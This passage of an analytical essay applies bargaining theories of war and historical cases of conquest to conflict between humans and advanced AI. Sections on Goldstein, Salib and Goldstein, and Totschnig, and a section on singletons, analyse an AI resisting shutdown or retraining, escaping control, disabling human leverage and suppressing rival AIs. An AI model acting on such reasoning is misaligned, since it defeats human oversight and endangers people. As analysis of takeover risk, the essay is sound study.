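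Fearon finds two main reasons why states miss such bargains. The first is that they disagree about who would win. If the stronger side thinks its chance of winning is 0.9 and the weaker side thinks its own is 0.4, they want at least 80 and 30, which add up to more than the 100 they have to divide. Talking may not help, because each side has reason to bluff or hide what it knows. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could hardly prove this without revealing how it planned to win.

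The second reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide are really commitment problems.

### When the weaker side is getting stronger

Suppose two sides divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. The stronger side would lose 10 by fighting, and its chance of winning is 0.8 now but will be only 0.3 next year. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to it. Even if the weaker side gives it all 100 this year to avoid a war, it might have to settle for 20 next year, because a war would then be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to it. Waiting could therefore bring it only 120, so it attacks.

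An 80–20 split in both years would have given the stronger side 160 and the weaker side 40, compared with the 150 and 30 they could expect from war. The weaker side would willingly promise that split, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise, and no court could enforce it. Fearon stresses that in such cases the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an invasion.

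A smaller shift would not have caused this war, since the stronger side waits if its chance next year will be above 0.6. The danger is greater when the two sides go on dividing 100 every year for ever. Let p₁ be the weaker side's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance from next year on. Let c be the stronger side's cost of war as a fraction of one year's stake, and δ the two sides' patience, measured as in Thompson's model. The stronger side then attacks if

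δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With p₁ at 0.2 and c at 0.1, this gives the following thresholds.

| Patience (δ) | The stronger side attacks if the weaker side's chance is about to rise above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 |

In Thompson's model, patience protects people because a patient AI values the taxes they will pay. Here it endangers them, because a patient ruler will fight a war this year to avoid slightly worse terms in every later year.

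The model assumes that the shift comes all at once. A gradual shift leaves more room for bargaining. A rising state can also avoid attack by giving up whatever is making it stronger, but it then has to rely on the other side's restraint. Carthage agreed to a large concession, but Finland refused a much smaller one in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

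### Carthage

Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, accepted Rome's peace terms in 201 BC after losing their second great war. It surrendered its elephants and all but ten of its warships, promised not to fight even in Africa without Roman permission, and agreed to pay 10,000 talents of silver over fifty years. It kept its own government. Ten years later it offered to pay off the whole debt at once, but Rome refused. Many historians think Rome valued the yearly reminder of its victory more than the silver.

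The payments ended in about 151 BC. Masinissa, the king of neighbouring Numidia and an ally of Rome, had been seizing Carthaginian land for decades, and Roman arbitrators had rarely stopped him. Carthage finally fought him without Rome's permission and lost. When Rome declared war in 149, the Carthaginians surrendered and sent 300 children of leading families as hostages. According to ancient accounts, they also handed over 200,000 sets of arms and 2,000 catapults. The consuls waited until then to tell them to abandon their city and settle at least ten miles from the sea. The Senate had promised them their freedom, laws and land, but had said nothing about the city. The Carthaginians shut the gates, made new weapons and held out until 146, when the Romans burned Carthage and sold some 50,000 survivors into slavery.

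The Greek historian Polybius, who was at the siege of Carthage, reported that Greeks already disagreed about Rome's motives. Some thought Rome had prudently removed a lasting threat, and others thought it had become greedy for power. Cato the Elder, the senator who campaigned for Carthage's destruction, had visited the city and been alarmed by its recovery. Carthage was 200 talents a year richer once its payments to Rome ended. Archaeologists have found a circular harbour there with room for about 170 warships. Carthage may have built it in these decades, in breach of its treaty with Rome. This evidence of recovery fits Fearon's model, in which a strong state acts before a weaker one recovers.

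But Carthage had just lost to Numidia and gave up its weapons when told to, so it can hardly have been an immediate danger. Ulrich Kahrstedt, a German historian, thought that Rome feared Numidia's king, Masinissa, who might have taken the city and united North Africa. William Harris, a historian of Roman imperialism, puts more weight on the Roman aristocracy's desire for glory and plunder. Rome also destroyed the Greek city of Corinth in 146 BC, though Corinth was no threat to its survival. Rome probably did fear Carthage, but fear is unlikely to have been its only motive.

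The payments may not have been what protected Carthage, even though Rome attacked soon after they stopped. Rome had become so rich from its conquests that it had stopped taxing its citizens directly in 167, and it could have demanded a new indemnity. It also did not need the city to tax the region. Rome made the surrounding country a province, and most of the farmers stayed and paid taxes to Rome. Seven towns that had sided with Rome kept their freedom.

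Disarmament did not save Carthage. It made Carthage less of a threat to Rome, but it also reduced the losses Rome expected from attacking. In the bargaining model, a side that is certain to lose can bargain only with the losses it would inflict on the attacker.

### The Dzungars

The Dzungars had been the Qing dynasty's most dangerous neighbours for about seventy years. They fought it for influence over Mongolia and Tibet, and in 1731 they destroyed much of a Qing army. After a succession struggle weakened them, Qing troops took the centre of their territory in 1755 almost without a fight.

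The Qianlong emperor at first planned to divide the Dzungars among four khans, each ruling his own people under Qing supervision, rather than exterminate them. He brought most of the army home because it was hard to feed so far from China. Amursana, a noble who had helped lead the invasion, wanted to rule all the Dzungars himself. Within months he rebelled, and his followers overwhelmed the small garrison left behind. The emperor tried again with other local leaders, and some of them rebelled too.

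He then ordered his generals to kill the fighting men and to give the women and children to other peoples as servants. Wei Yuan, a nineteenth-century Chinese historian, estimated that 40 percent of the Dzungars died of smallpox, 30 percent were killed by Qing troops, and 20 percent fled to Russia or the Kazakhs. Peter Perdue, a historian of the Qing conquests, regards the killing as a deliberate attempt to end the threat for good.

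The Qing faced something like Fearon's commitment problem. A Dzungar leader could promise loyalty while Qing soldiers were in his camp, but he would have less reason to keep the promise once they left. Keeping them there permanently was expensive, and herders on a distant steppe paid little tax to cover it. Fear and lack of revenue both made killing the Dzungars more attractive, and we cannot tell from this case alone which mattered more.

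The Qing's treatment of the Dzungars' neighbours suggests that fear explains the massacre of the Dzungars better than general hatred or the low value of herders does. The Muslim farmers south of the mountains, ancestors of many of today's Uyghurs, also resisted. The Qing conquered them by 1759, then taxed them and governed them through local officials called begs. These farmers produced more taxable goods than the Dzungars and had never been a comparable military rival. In 1771 the Torghuts, Mongols closely related to the Dzungars, arrived from the Volga after a terrible journey. They were also herders and would not have paid much tax, but the Qing gave them livestock and some of the emptied pasture. The Torghuts were too weak to be dangerous, and they were useful for filling the land.

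### Melos

In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small Aegean island and Spartan colony that had stayed out of the Athenian empire. The historian Thucydides describes a debate between the Athenian envoys and the island's leaders, though he was not there and probably composed much of it himself. In his account, the Athenians worry that their subjects would take the independence of a weak island as a sign that Athens was afraid to attack it. They do not claim that Melos itself could ever threaten them. The Melians reply that attacking a neutral state will turn all the other neutrals into enemies.

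Athens offered to let the Melians keep their land if they joined its alliance and paid tribute. They refused, hoping for help from Sparta that never came. They surrendered after a siege of several months. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and sent 500 settlers to take over the land.

Fearon's model can accommodate this motive. A state may prefer to fight a war that isn't worth fighting for its own sake if conceding in one dispute would lead others to think it has too much to lose from fighting. Similarly, a small state that expects to lose may still fight to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Fearon gives the Finns and the Chechens as examples.

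Concern for reputation did not always lead Athens to massacre people. The city of Mytilene revolted in 428 BC and surrendered the following year. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all its men, then changed its mind the next day and executed only those it held most responsible. In Thucydides' account, Diodotus argues that rebels who expect to die will hold out to the end, and that a ruined city pays no tribute. Athens had once assessed Melos for 15 talents of tribute a year but apparently never collected it. It gave up any chance of that income when it destroyed the community, although the settlers could use the land.

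The reputation did not last either. Three years later Athens lost a huge expedition in Sicily, and many of its subjects revolted. They had feared Athens only while it was strong enough to punish them.

### War with an AI of human ability

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the bargaining model to AIs that have roughly human-level abilities, have goals that conflict with people's, and can plan around what people will do. Goldstein excludes far more powerful systems because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and models of war don't apply when the gap is as large as the one between people and ants.

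Within that limit, he expects information failures and commitment problems to be especially likely. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and they might fight one mainly over computer networks. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so be certain they would win.

The commitment problem arises because AIs are likely to keep getting stronger, sometimes in sudden jumps, particularly if they begin to improve themselves. Humans, as the declining power, would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. As with Stalin's islands, some of the things the two sides might bargain over would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and one that won the right to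 improve itself would be stronger.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war might be hard to limit once it had started. He draws on Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have similar things to lose. But AIs might have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres might be in human cities.

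He suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs citizenship or even a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Slower growth would address the commitment problem directly. A separate territory might help contain a war, but AIs could also grow stronger there without supervision, which would make a preventive attack more tempting.

### Could legal rights make a bargain hold?

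In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, an attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. They chose the model's payoffs to illustrate current law, under which AIs are property.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
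| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

A law that only protected AIs from deletion might not help, because humans could exploit them instead. Suppose the law also gives the AIs 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans would get from a one-sided attack. The AIs now get more by obeying than by fighting, and humans still get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999, and humans could get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. Since these protections take from humans to benefit AIs, AIs would also have good reason to expect humans to withdraw them later.

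Humans and AIs could both gain from contracts that courts enforce. An AI might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But thousands of ordinary contracts would give both sides an income that they would lose by attacking. Each side would then do best to cooperate if the other will, and to attack otherwise, so peace would be possible but would still depend on trust.

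One objection is that AIs could use their earnings to become more powerful, which would recreate the commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein propose that an AI could lose its rights if it bought weapons or improved itself without human oversight. They also suggest that humans keep some way to harm an AI that attacks, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. They concede that none of this would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. If the first AIs that people considered for rights were that powerful, they write, humanity would be dead whether or not it granted them.

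Even below that level, the proposal works only while human courts can enforce their judgments against AIs. Carthage had a treaty with Rome and kept up its payments for fifty years, but when it complained about Masinissa's seizures, it could appeal only to Rome.

### Could controlling an AI provoke it?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025) that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI might regard humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. They have concentrated instead on an AI that causes a catastrophe while pursuing its assigned objective. If humans and an AI could each destroy the other, all-out war might follow, and attempts to keep the AI under control might help to cause it.

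The neglect is not complete, since Bostrom's takeover scenario allows for an AI that kills people at the outset to remove opposition. But Totschnig's warning about control is fair for the period when both sides are vulnerable. The AI would be in the position of Monteiro's minor powers, which arm because they fear the unipole and so give it a reason to attack. Humans would not necessarily be safer if they gave up control, because an AI that did not fear them could still destroy them as a by-product of something else, and they would have lost their means of stopping it.

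### What a secure singleton might still fear

In Fearon's formula, the weaker side's chance of beating a true singleton would be zero both now and later, so the singleton would have no reason to start a preventive war. A singleton would also have less need for a reputation. Athens made an example of Melos because it had subjects who might revolt and other cities that might help them. A singleton might still punish one human community to frighten others, but only if disobedience harmed it in some way.

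The same security would leave humans with almost nothing to bargain with. A side that is sure to lose a war can demand no more than the winner would lose by fighting it, and a singleton might lose almost nothing. Any device that let humans impose serious losses on the singleton would give them some leverage, but it would also give the singleton a reason to fear them. An AI that was becoming a singleton would want to disable the device first.

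A superintelligence might also fear humans because they would already have shown that they could build one. A second superintelligence might be a serious competitor even if human armies were not. Yudkowsky and Soares count this among the reasons an AI might act against people early. The danger would be greatest just after the first AI escaped control, when other laboratories might be only months behind and it could not yet stop them.

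Even a very small risk of a rival could matter more to an AI than the resources people use. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that humans would build a rival that took half of everything, the AI's expected loss would be one part in two million. That is about 2,750 times the loss from delaying its expansion into space by a year, which is about one part in 5.5 billion. The argument that an AI could spare people while giving up little is therefore incomplete unless it also accounts for what it would take to keep them from building another AI.

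But a singleton could reduce the risk without killing everyone. People need advanced chips and a lot of electricity to train a powerful AI, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. A singleton could close those factories, confiscate existing chips and watch for attempts to make more. In this example, it would have to reduce the chance of a rival to about one in 2.7 billion before the expected loss was as small as that from a year's delay. It might manage that if its surveillance were good enough to make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Rome and the Qing could not watch people nearly so closely. The Qing struggled even to feed a garrison among the Dzungars, whereas a singleton could keep one everywhere.

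An AI might also be unsure whether it was a singleton. Bostrom defines a singleton by what a ruler can do, and a ruler can be mistaken about that. The AI might suspect that people had hidden a data centre, or would find a way to train a powerful AI on much less hardware. If it cared even slightly about people, it could respond by tightening its controls on them, but if it cared nothing for them, it would have little reason to accept any remaining risk.

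A singleton that kept people alive would therefore probably keep them away from the tools they had used to create it. Rome's last demand of the Carthaginians was similar. They could live, but only if they moved ten miles inland, where they could not launch another fleet.

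## Does restraint depend on rivals and norms?

By 149 BC no other power was both willing and able to save Carthage from Rome. Many other weak states have had more protection from outsiders. A rival of the strong state may defend them, other governments may punish a conquest, or the strong state may hold back because it wants other governments' good opinion or expects to need their help later. A singleton has no rival and no other government to answer to, so the relevance of the historical record depends on how much of the restraint came from outsiders.

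### Which states died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of state death, the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. According to her *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), a state died about once every three years from 1816 to 1945, even though the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. If there were roughly 65 states at a time, each had about a 1 in 195 chance of dying in a given year, or about 40 percent over a century. About a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945. Around half of those that have died violently since 1816 later came back, as Poland did.

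Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, estimated statistically how a state's circumstances change its chance of dying in any given year. Knowt's student notes on the article give 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. By those figures, about 17 percent of the states died violently. This is lower than the quarter in Fazal's later essay, probably because she later used a longer list of states.

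The article's main findings are that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, that violent state death almost stopped after 1945, and that a state's power had little to do with whether it survived. Based on the figures in the student notes, a buffer state was about 2.4 times as likely as another state to die violently in a given year, and the risk after 1945 was about 6 percent of the earlier risk.

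The finding about power seems to suggest that the strong tolerate the weak, since weakness alone did not doom a state. But the study covers only recognised states, so it provides little evidence about the very weak.

### Why rivalry endangers the states in between

Buffer states have been less safe than other states, even though a neighbour that attacked one would have to reckon with its rival. Fazal explains that rivalry endangers them because each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain resources and a better position for the next war. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

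Suppose two rivals would both prefer the buffer to stay independent, because it keeps their armies apart. One rival's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other leaves the buffer alone | The other tries to seize it |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the buffer alone | 3 | −2 |
| It tries to seize the buffer | 2 | 0 |

If q is the chance that the other power will try to seize the buffer, restraint is worth 3(1 − q) − 2q, or 3 − 5q, and seizing is worth 2(1 − q), or 2 − 2q. Restraint is better only when q is below one-third. Two powers that both want the buffer to survive may therefore destroy it if each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will try to seize it. Promises don't help much, since a government planning an attack would make them too.

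Poland is the standard case. Austria, Prussia and Russia each worried about what the others would gain from it, and between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of it among themselves. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 after fighting China and Russia for influence there. A distant rival can cause the same fear. According to the student notes, Fazal's case studies include the Dominican Republic, which the United States occupied in 1916 because it feared that Germany would get a foothold in the Caribbean.

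*When States Die* (Valeriano and Benthuysen, 2012) sets a territorial explanation of state death against Fazal's. Disputes over land could both place a state between rivals and lead to its death, in which case its location would not be the real cause. The political scientist Douglas Lemke tested this on a much larger set of polities in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of his book on state death. He found strong support for the danger of being a buffer and none for territorial disputes as the underlying cause. He also found that buffers lost more of their wars.

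Some buffer states have survived because their neighbours made a deal. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of the central plain of Siam, now Thailand, which lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Siam lost Laos and other outlying lands to the two empires but was never a colony. A distant power that doesn't want the land can also help, as the United States helped Kuwait in 1991. Thompson expects people to do better when several AIs compete for them, but that depends on people being able to leave, whereas Poland could not move away from its neighbours.

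A singleton would have no rival racing it to seize a buffer, which removes one reason to take over a weaker community but also one reason to leave it alone. In the example, restraint is worth 3 because the buffer keeps a rival's army at a distance. Without a rival, that benefit disappears, and the choice depends on what the place and its people are worth for other purposes.

### A norm with an army behind it

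Fazal attributes much of the change after 1945 to a norm against conquest, the expectation that states do not take other states' territory by force. She argues in *State Death* (2007) that American power imposed this norm on other states. She traces it to President Woodrow Wilson, who proposed mutual guarantees of territorial integrity at the end of the First World War. By then the United States had finished expanding across the continent and had little use for conquest. It helped write the prohibition into the United Nations Charter in 1945, and newly independent states wrote similar commitments into their regional organisations.

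Fazal thinks governments obey the norm against conquest for different reasons. Some have no territorial ambitions, and some find conquest inconceivable. Others fear punishment or believe that settled borders serve their interests by preventing wars.

Strong states kept invading weak ones but mostly stopped moving the borders. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam overthrew the government of Cambodia in 1978–79. Both installed friendlier regimes but claimed little or no land. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, though the United States did not want to keep either country. The norm therefore seems to have led strong states to set up client states and rule indirectly where they would otherwise have annexed land. That can save lives, because armies sent to take land often attack civilians to subdue or empty it. But the norm can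 also harm people whose own rulers are the danger. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, did not need a strong army to defend his borders and could concentrate on enriching himself.

*Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) reproduces data compiled by the political scientist Mark Zacher that show how much changed after 1945. The last column is calculated from those figures.

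| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts after which territory changed hands | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

States went on fighting over territory after 1945, but they kept the land they took much less often. Territory changed hands after about 0.22 conflicts a year between 1946 and 2000, slightly more than the 0.19 a year between 1815 and 1917. But the world had far more states in the later period, so the risk to any one of them fell. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, while attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier scholars had recognised. A government that wants land now tends to seize a small piece and hope that the owner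 won't go to war over it.

Nuclear weapons also discouraged conquest by making great-power war far more dangerous, and trade did so by giving rich countries access to resources they would once have had to conquer. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, separates explanations like these from those that depend on norms and American leadership, because they have different implications for the future. If governments want land less than they used to, the restraint could outlast the norm. He estimates that about 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Latin American and African states did not need the United States to impose agreement on their borders. Latin American states had resolved most of their border conflicts by the 1930s, and African governments agreed to keep their colonial borders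 because reopening them would have endangered nearly every government.

Mutual vulnerability of this kind gives equals a good reason for restraint. Kenya does not want to reopen borders partly because it could lose by doing so. A singleton would not have this reason for restraint, because it has no rival that could make it lose.

### Who belongs to the club

Goettlich points out that between 1815 and 1914, European states never conquered territory from one another's formally established colonies, though they had often fought over colonies in the previous century. He disputes the usual account that conquest was normal before 1914 and illegitimate after 1945. He attributes the change to a body of law and custom he calls an "etiquette of thieves", under which Europeans respected one another's colonial boundaries while denying that the people inside them had any sovereignty.

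He tests this on the occasions when the etiquette came closest to failing. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, on the edge of Afghanistan, whose foreign relations Britain controlled. Britain prepared for war, but a boundary commission the two empires had already set up kept working, and Russia gave up other land to keep Panjdeh. In 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, shortly before a much stronger Anglo-Egyptian force. Both governments argued at length that they had not violated the other's territory, and France withdrew. Britain meanwhile claimed the region by right of conquest from the Sudanese state whose army it had just slaughtered.

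Fashoda is weaker evidence for law than Panjdeh, because Britain had overwhelming military superiority there and France might have backed down anyway. Colonial rivals in this period also fought no wars in Europe that could have spread to their colonies. Still, the great powers clearly applied a double standard. In 1856 they formally committed themselves to the Ottoman Empire's territorial integrity, but they did not regard it as fully civilised, and Europeans went on taking its provinces.

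Fazal found a similar hierarchy in her cases. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to die than states in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted their consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and the Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it annexed all three. The embassies themselves may not have protected states, since a government has little reason to open one in a place it hopes to annex.

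Lemke's data also cover what he calls territorial contenders, which are either polities that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland, or rebels strong enough to keep a government out. Lemke (2025), in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, found that in the developing world, the only part he studied, death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for sovereign states. If the norm against conquest explained why states stopped dying, recognised states should have benefited most, because it is a rule among them. Fazal's result disappears when the developed world is left out.

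This is a serious problem for the claim that a worldwide norm saved weak states. The fall in state deaths may be due in good part to conditions in Europe, where American and Soviet armies faced each other with nuclear weapons. But Lemke defines state death more broadly than Fazal does. Gleditsch, a scholar of conflict, points out in a short review that Lemke includes cases in which a territorial contender replaces a government. A norm against taking land does not forbid that, so rebels could keep overthrowing recognised governments without breaking it. Gleditsch still thinks the findings fit the idea of an international society with rules better than they fit realism, which explains states' behaviour mainly by power.

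Even with lower risk on average, not every unrecognised polity survived. In September 2023 Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that had governed itself for three decades without recognition. More than 100,000 people, nearly the entire population, fled within days. Other governments did very little, and Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, takes this as a sign that the norm is weakening. But most of the world regarded the region as part of Azerbaijan, so the norm had never clearly covered it.

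### Ukraine and Greenland

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first attempt in more than thirty years to conquer an internationally recognised country outright. After Russia took Crimea in 2014, Fazal described Ukraine as a kind of buffer between Russia and NATO, the American-led alliance. In an interview that year, E-International Relations' *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), she guessed that the West would have responded much more strongly if Russia had tried to take the whole country. When Russia did try in 2022, Western governments imposed sweeping sanctions and armed Ukraine. They did not send troops, as they had after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and Iraq had none.

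Most members of the United Nations rejected Russia's annexation of Crimea and four other regions, but Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) describes the outrage as weakening over time. Many governments kept normal relations with Moscow. Some accused the United States of a double standard because it had invaded Iraq in 2003.

The United States has since pressed for a settlement that would weaken Ukraine's hold on its eastern regions. In October, Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) relayed a report that Washington wanted a zone without troops there. Under the plan, Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in exchange for investment and EU membership, and Russia would get sanctions relief. Ukraine refused to surrender territory. When talks opened in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, Russia was still demanding the part of the Donetsk region it had failed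 to conquer, according to Zoria's *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A few days later, President Zelenskiy told reporters about another American request concerning Donetsk and neighbouring Luhansk, which he said was new (The Irish Times, *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington's negotiation tactics*, 2026).

Nearly five years of war in Ukraine have shown that the norm against conquest could not stop a nuclear-armed state determined to break it. The norm probably helped Ukraine get weapons and money, but Ukrainians did the fighting that kept most of their country out of Russian hands. Fazal worries less about another invasion on this scale than about a settlement that gives Russia some land with foreign approval, because other governments would then expect to get away with small conquests.

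The dispute over Greenland tested whether the United States, the norm's main sponsor, would follow it. The island has about 57,000 people and governs itself within the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally. President Trump repeatedly threatened to annex it, citing national security, and a standoff of several months followed (Sutherland, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). It ended on 22 September 2026, when Trump signed a security agreement with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland at the United Nations (ABC News, *Trump signs security agreement with Greenland and Denmark, but isn't 'complete' change*, 2026). Trump claimed that the deal gave the United States "permanent control" over the island's security. Denmark and Greenland insisted that they had not ceded sovereignty (The Irish Times, *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty*, 2026).

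The United States could have occupied Greenland in a day, so something other than local resistance held it back. The norm against conquest and the likely damage to NATO are plausible reasons. Another is that annexation would have added little, because a 1951 defence agreement, which the new deal amends, already allowed American bases on the island. The outcome resembles others since 1945, in which strong states got much of what they wanted from weaker ones without changing borders. But the episode also supports a warning in Fazal's 2007 book that a norm resting on American power would be in danger if American preferences changed.

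### Do threatened states usually combine?

A norm backed by one strong state fails if that state loses interest, but other states might still join forces against a conqueror. Many scholars have treated this balancing as close to a law. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, wrote that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Nearly all the evidence for this claim came from modern Europe.

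Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the claim with eight case studies of other systems over more than two thousand years, including the Assyrian Middle East, ancient India, the rise of Rome and pre-Columbian America. They concluded that much of the accepted wisdom about balancing "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". Some systems stayed divided for centuries, but others came under a single dominant state, and threatened states often failed to combine in time. Fighting a rising power is a public good in Olson's sense, so each state would rather leave it to the others.

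In a companion article, the same group of scholars found that one state was likely to dominate when it could absorb and govern what it conquered and no new major power arrived from outside the system. An AI whose copies were good administrators would meet the first condition. The second already holds, because there are no undiscovered continents from which a new power could arrive.

China between 656 and 221 BC is the clearest failure of balancing. Much like early modern Europe, it had many independent states, shifting alliances and frequent wars, yet the state of Qin conquered all its rivals. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) explains this outcome by arguing that conquerors can overcome the opposing alliances and rising costs they normally face as they expand. They can do so by dividing their enemies, using deceit and brutality, and reforming their own state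 so that it can raise more soldiers and taxes.

From the middle of the fourth century BC, Qin registered households, conscripted peasants and replaced hereditary lords with appointed officials. A century later its minister Fan Ju advised the king to befriend distant states while attacking near ones. After the battle of Changping in 260 BC, Qin's army killed its prisoners from the state of Zhao. Ancient historians put the number at 400,000, which is probably an exaggeration. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered the six remaining states. Qi, the easternmost, had stayed out of the fighting and surrendered last, when no other state was left to help it.

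Qin then had no equal in the Chinese world, though it still had enemies on the northern steppe. It abolished the old kingdoms, kept no client kings, divided the land into provinces under its own officials and moved 120,000 leading families to the capital, where it could watch them. Most other people stayed put and went on farming, paying taxes and building roads and walls for the new empire. Having no rivals let Qin eliminate the other governments, but it still wanted their subjects' labour and left most of them alive. Rebels overthrew the dynasty about fifteen years later, a danger that a true singleton would not face.

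### Korea and Vietnam under the Ming

Later Chinese dynasties treated some of their neighbours very differently. Under the tributary system, Korean and Vietnamese kings sent missions with gifts to the emperor, acknowledged his higher rank and asked him to confirm their titles. In return they received gifts and trade, and they ran their own countries. In his chapter of the volume that Kaufman and colleagues edited, David Kang argues that East Asia was stable because its states accepted this hierarchy instead of balancing against China. He counts only two major wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841.

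The count leaves out the Manchus' invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636, just before they conquered China, and a Chinese army's brief occupation of Hanoi in 1788. Even with those added, Korea was much safer beside China than Poland was between its three neighbours.

In one of Kang's two wars, a Chinese emperor did attempt conquest. The founder of the Ming dynasty, who ruled from 1368 to 1398, left his descendants a list of fifteen countries they should not invade, including Korea and Vietnam. His reasons were practical. These countries were remote, their land would not support an occupation and their people would not make useful subjects. His son, the Yongle emperor, ignored the advice. In 1406 he sent an army into Vietnam, ostensibly to punish a usurper, and the next year he annexed it as a province. Revolts began almost at once. Lê Lợi, a landowner, led a rebellion from 1418, and the Ming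 withdrew after his troops destroyed a relief army in 1427. Lê Lợi made himself emperor at home but sent tribute to Beijing, and within a decade the Ming had recognised his dynasty's kings.

The Ming came to tolerate Vietnam as a tributary because their expensive attempt to hold it as a province had failed, and a stronger Ming might have kept it. Korea is better evidence that accepting the hierarchy brought safety, since the Ming never tried to annex it. But the Ming also had Mongol enemies to the north and Japan across the sea, and a friendly Korea was useful against both. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, planning to go on to conquer China, Ming troops fought to save Korea.

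Kang thinks shared culture mattered. Korea and Vietnam used Chinese writing and modelled their governments on China's, while the steppe peoples did not, and China fought the steppe peoples much more often. This resembles the European etiquette, which also protected those the strong regarded as civilised. Paying tribute to China did not always protect a state. In 1471 Vietnam destroyed the capital of Champa, a kingdom to its south that also sent missions to Beijing, and killed tens of thousands of people, according to Vietnam's own chronicle. The Ming complained but did not intervene.

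### Why a leading state might tie its own hands

John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state may restrain itself even when it could conquer others. A state that has just won a major war can dominate the losers and its own allies, leave them alone, or build institutions that limit what it can do to them. It may choose to build institutions because it expects to decline. Rules that favour it can outlast its dominance, and weaker states will accept those rules if they get some protection from domination.

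Suppose a leading state can take 10 a year from the system while it is dominant but only 2 a year after it declines. If it binds itself to shared rules now, it gets 7 a year throughout. Let w be the share of its future it expects to spend dominant, giving less weight to distant years. Without rules it can expect an average of 10w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 8w, a year. This is less than 7 when w is below 0.625, so binding itself is then the better choice. A state that expects never to decline has a w of 1 and would give up 3 a year by binding itself.

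Ikenberry also argues that willing partners need less policing, which gives a leader a reason for restraint even if its power will never decline. If dominating the others brought in 10 a year but cost 4 in soldiers and bribes, the leader would keep 6 and would prefer the 7 it gets under shared rules. If enforcement cost only 0.1, the leader would keep 9.9 and would no longer have this reason for restraint.

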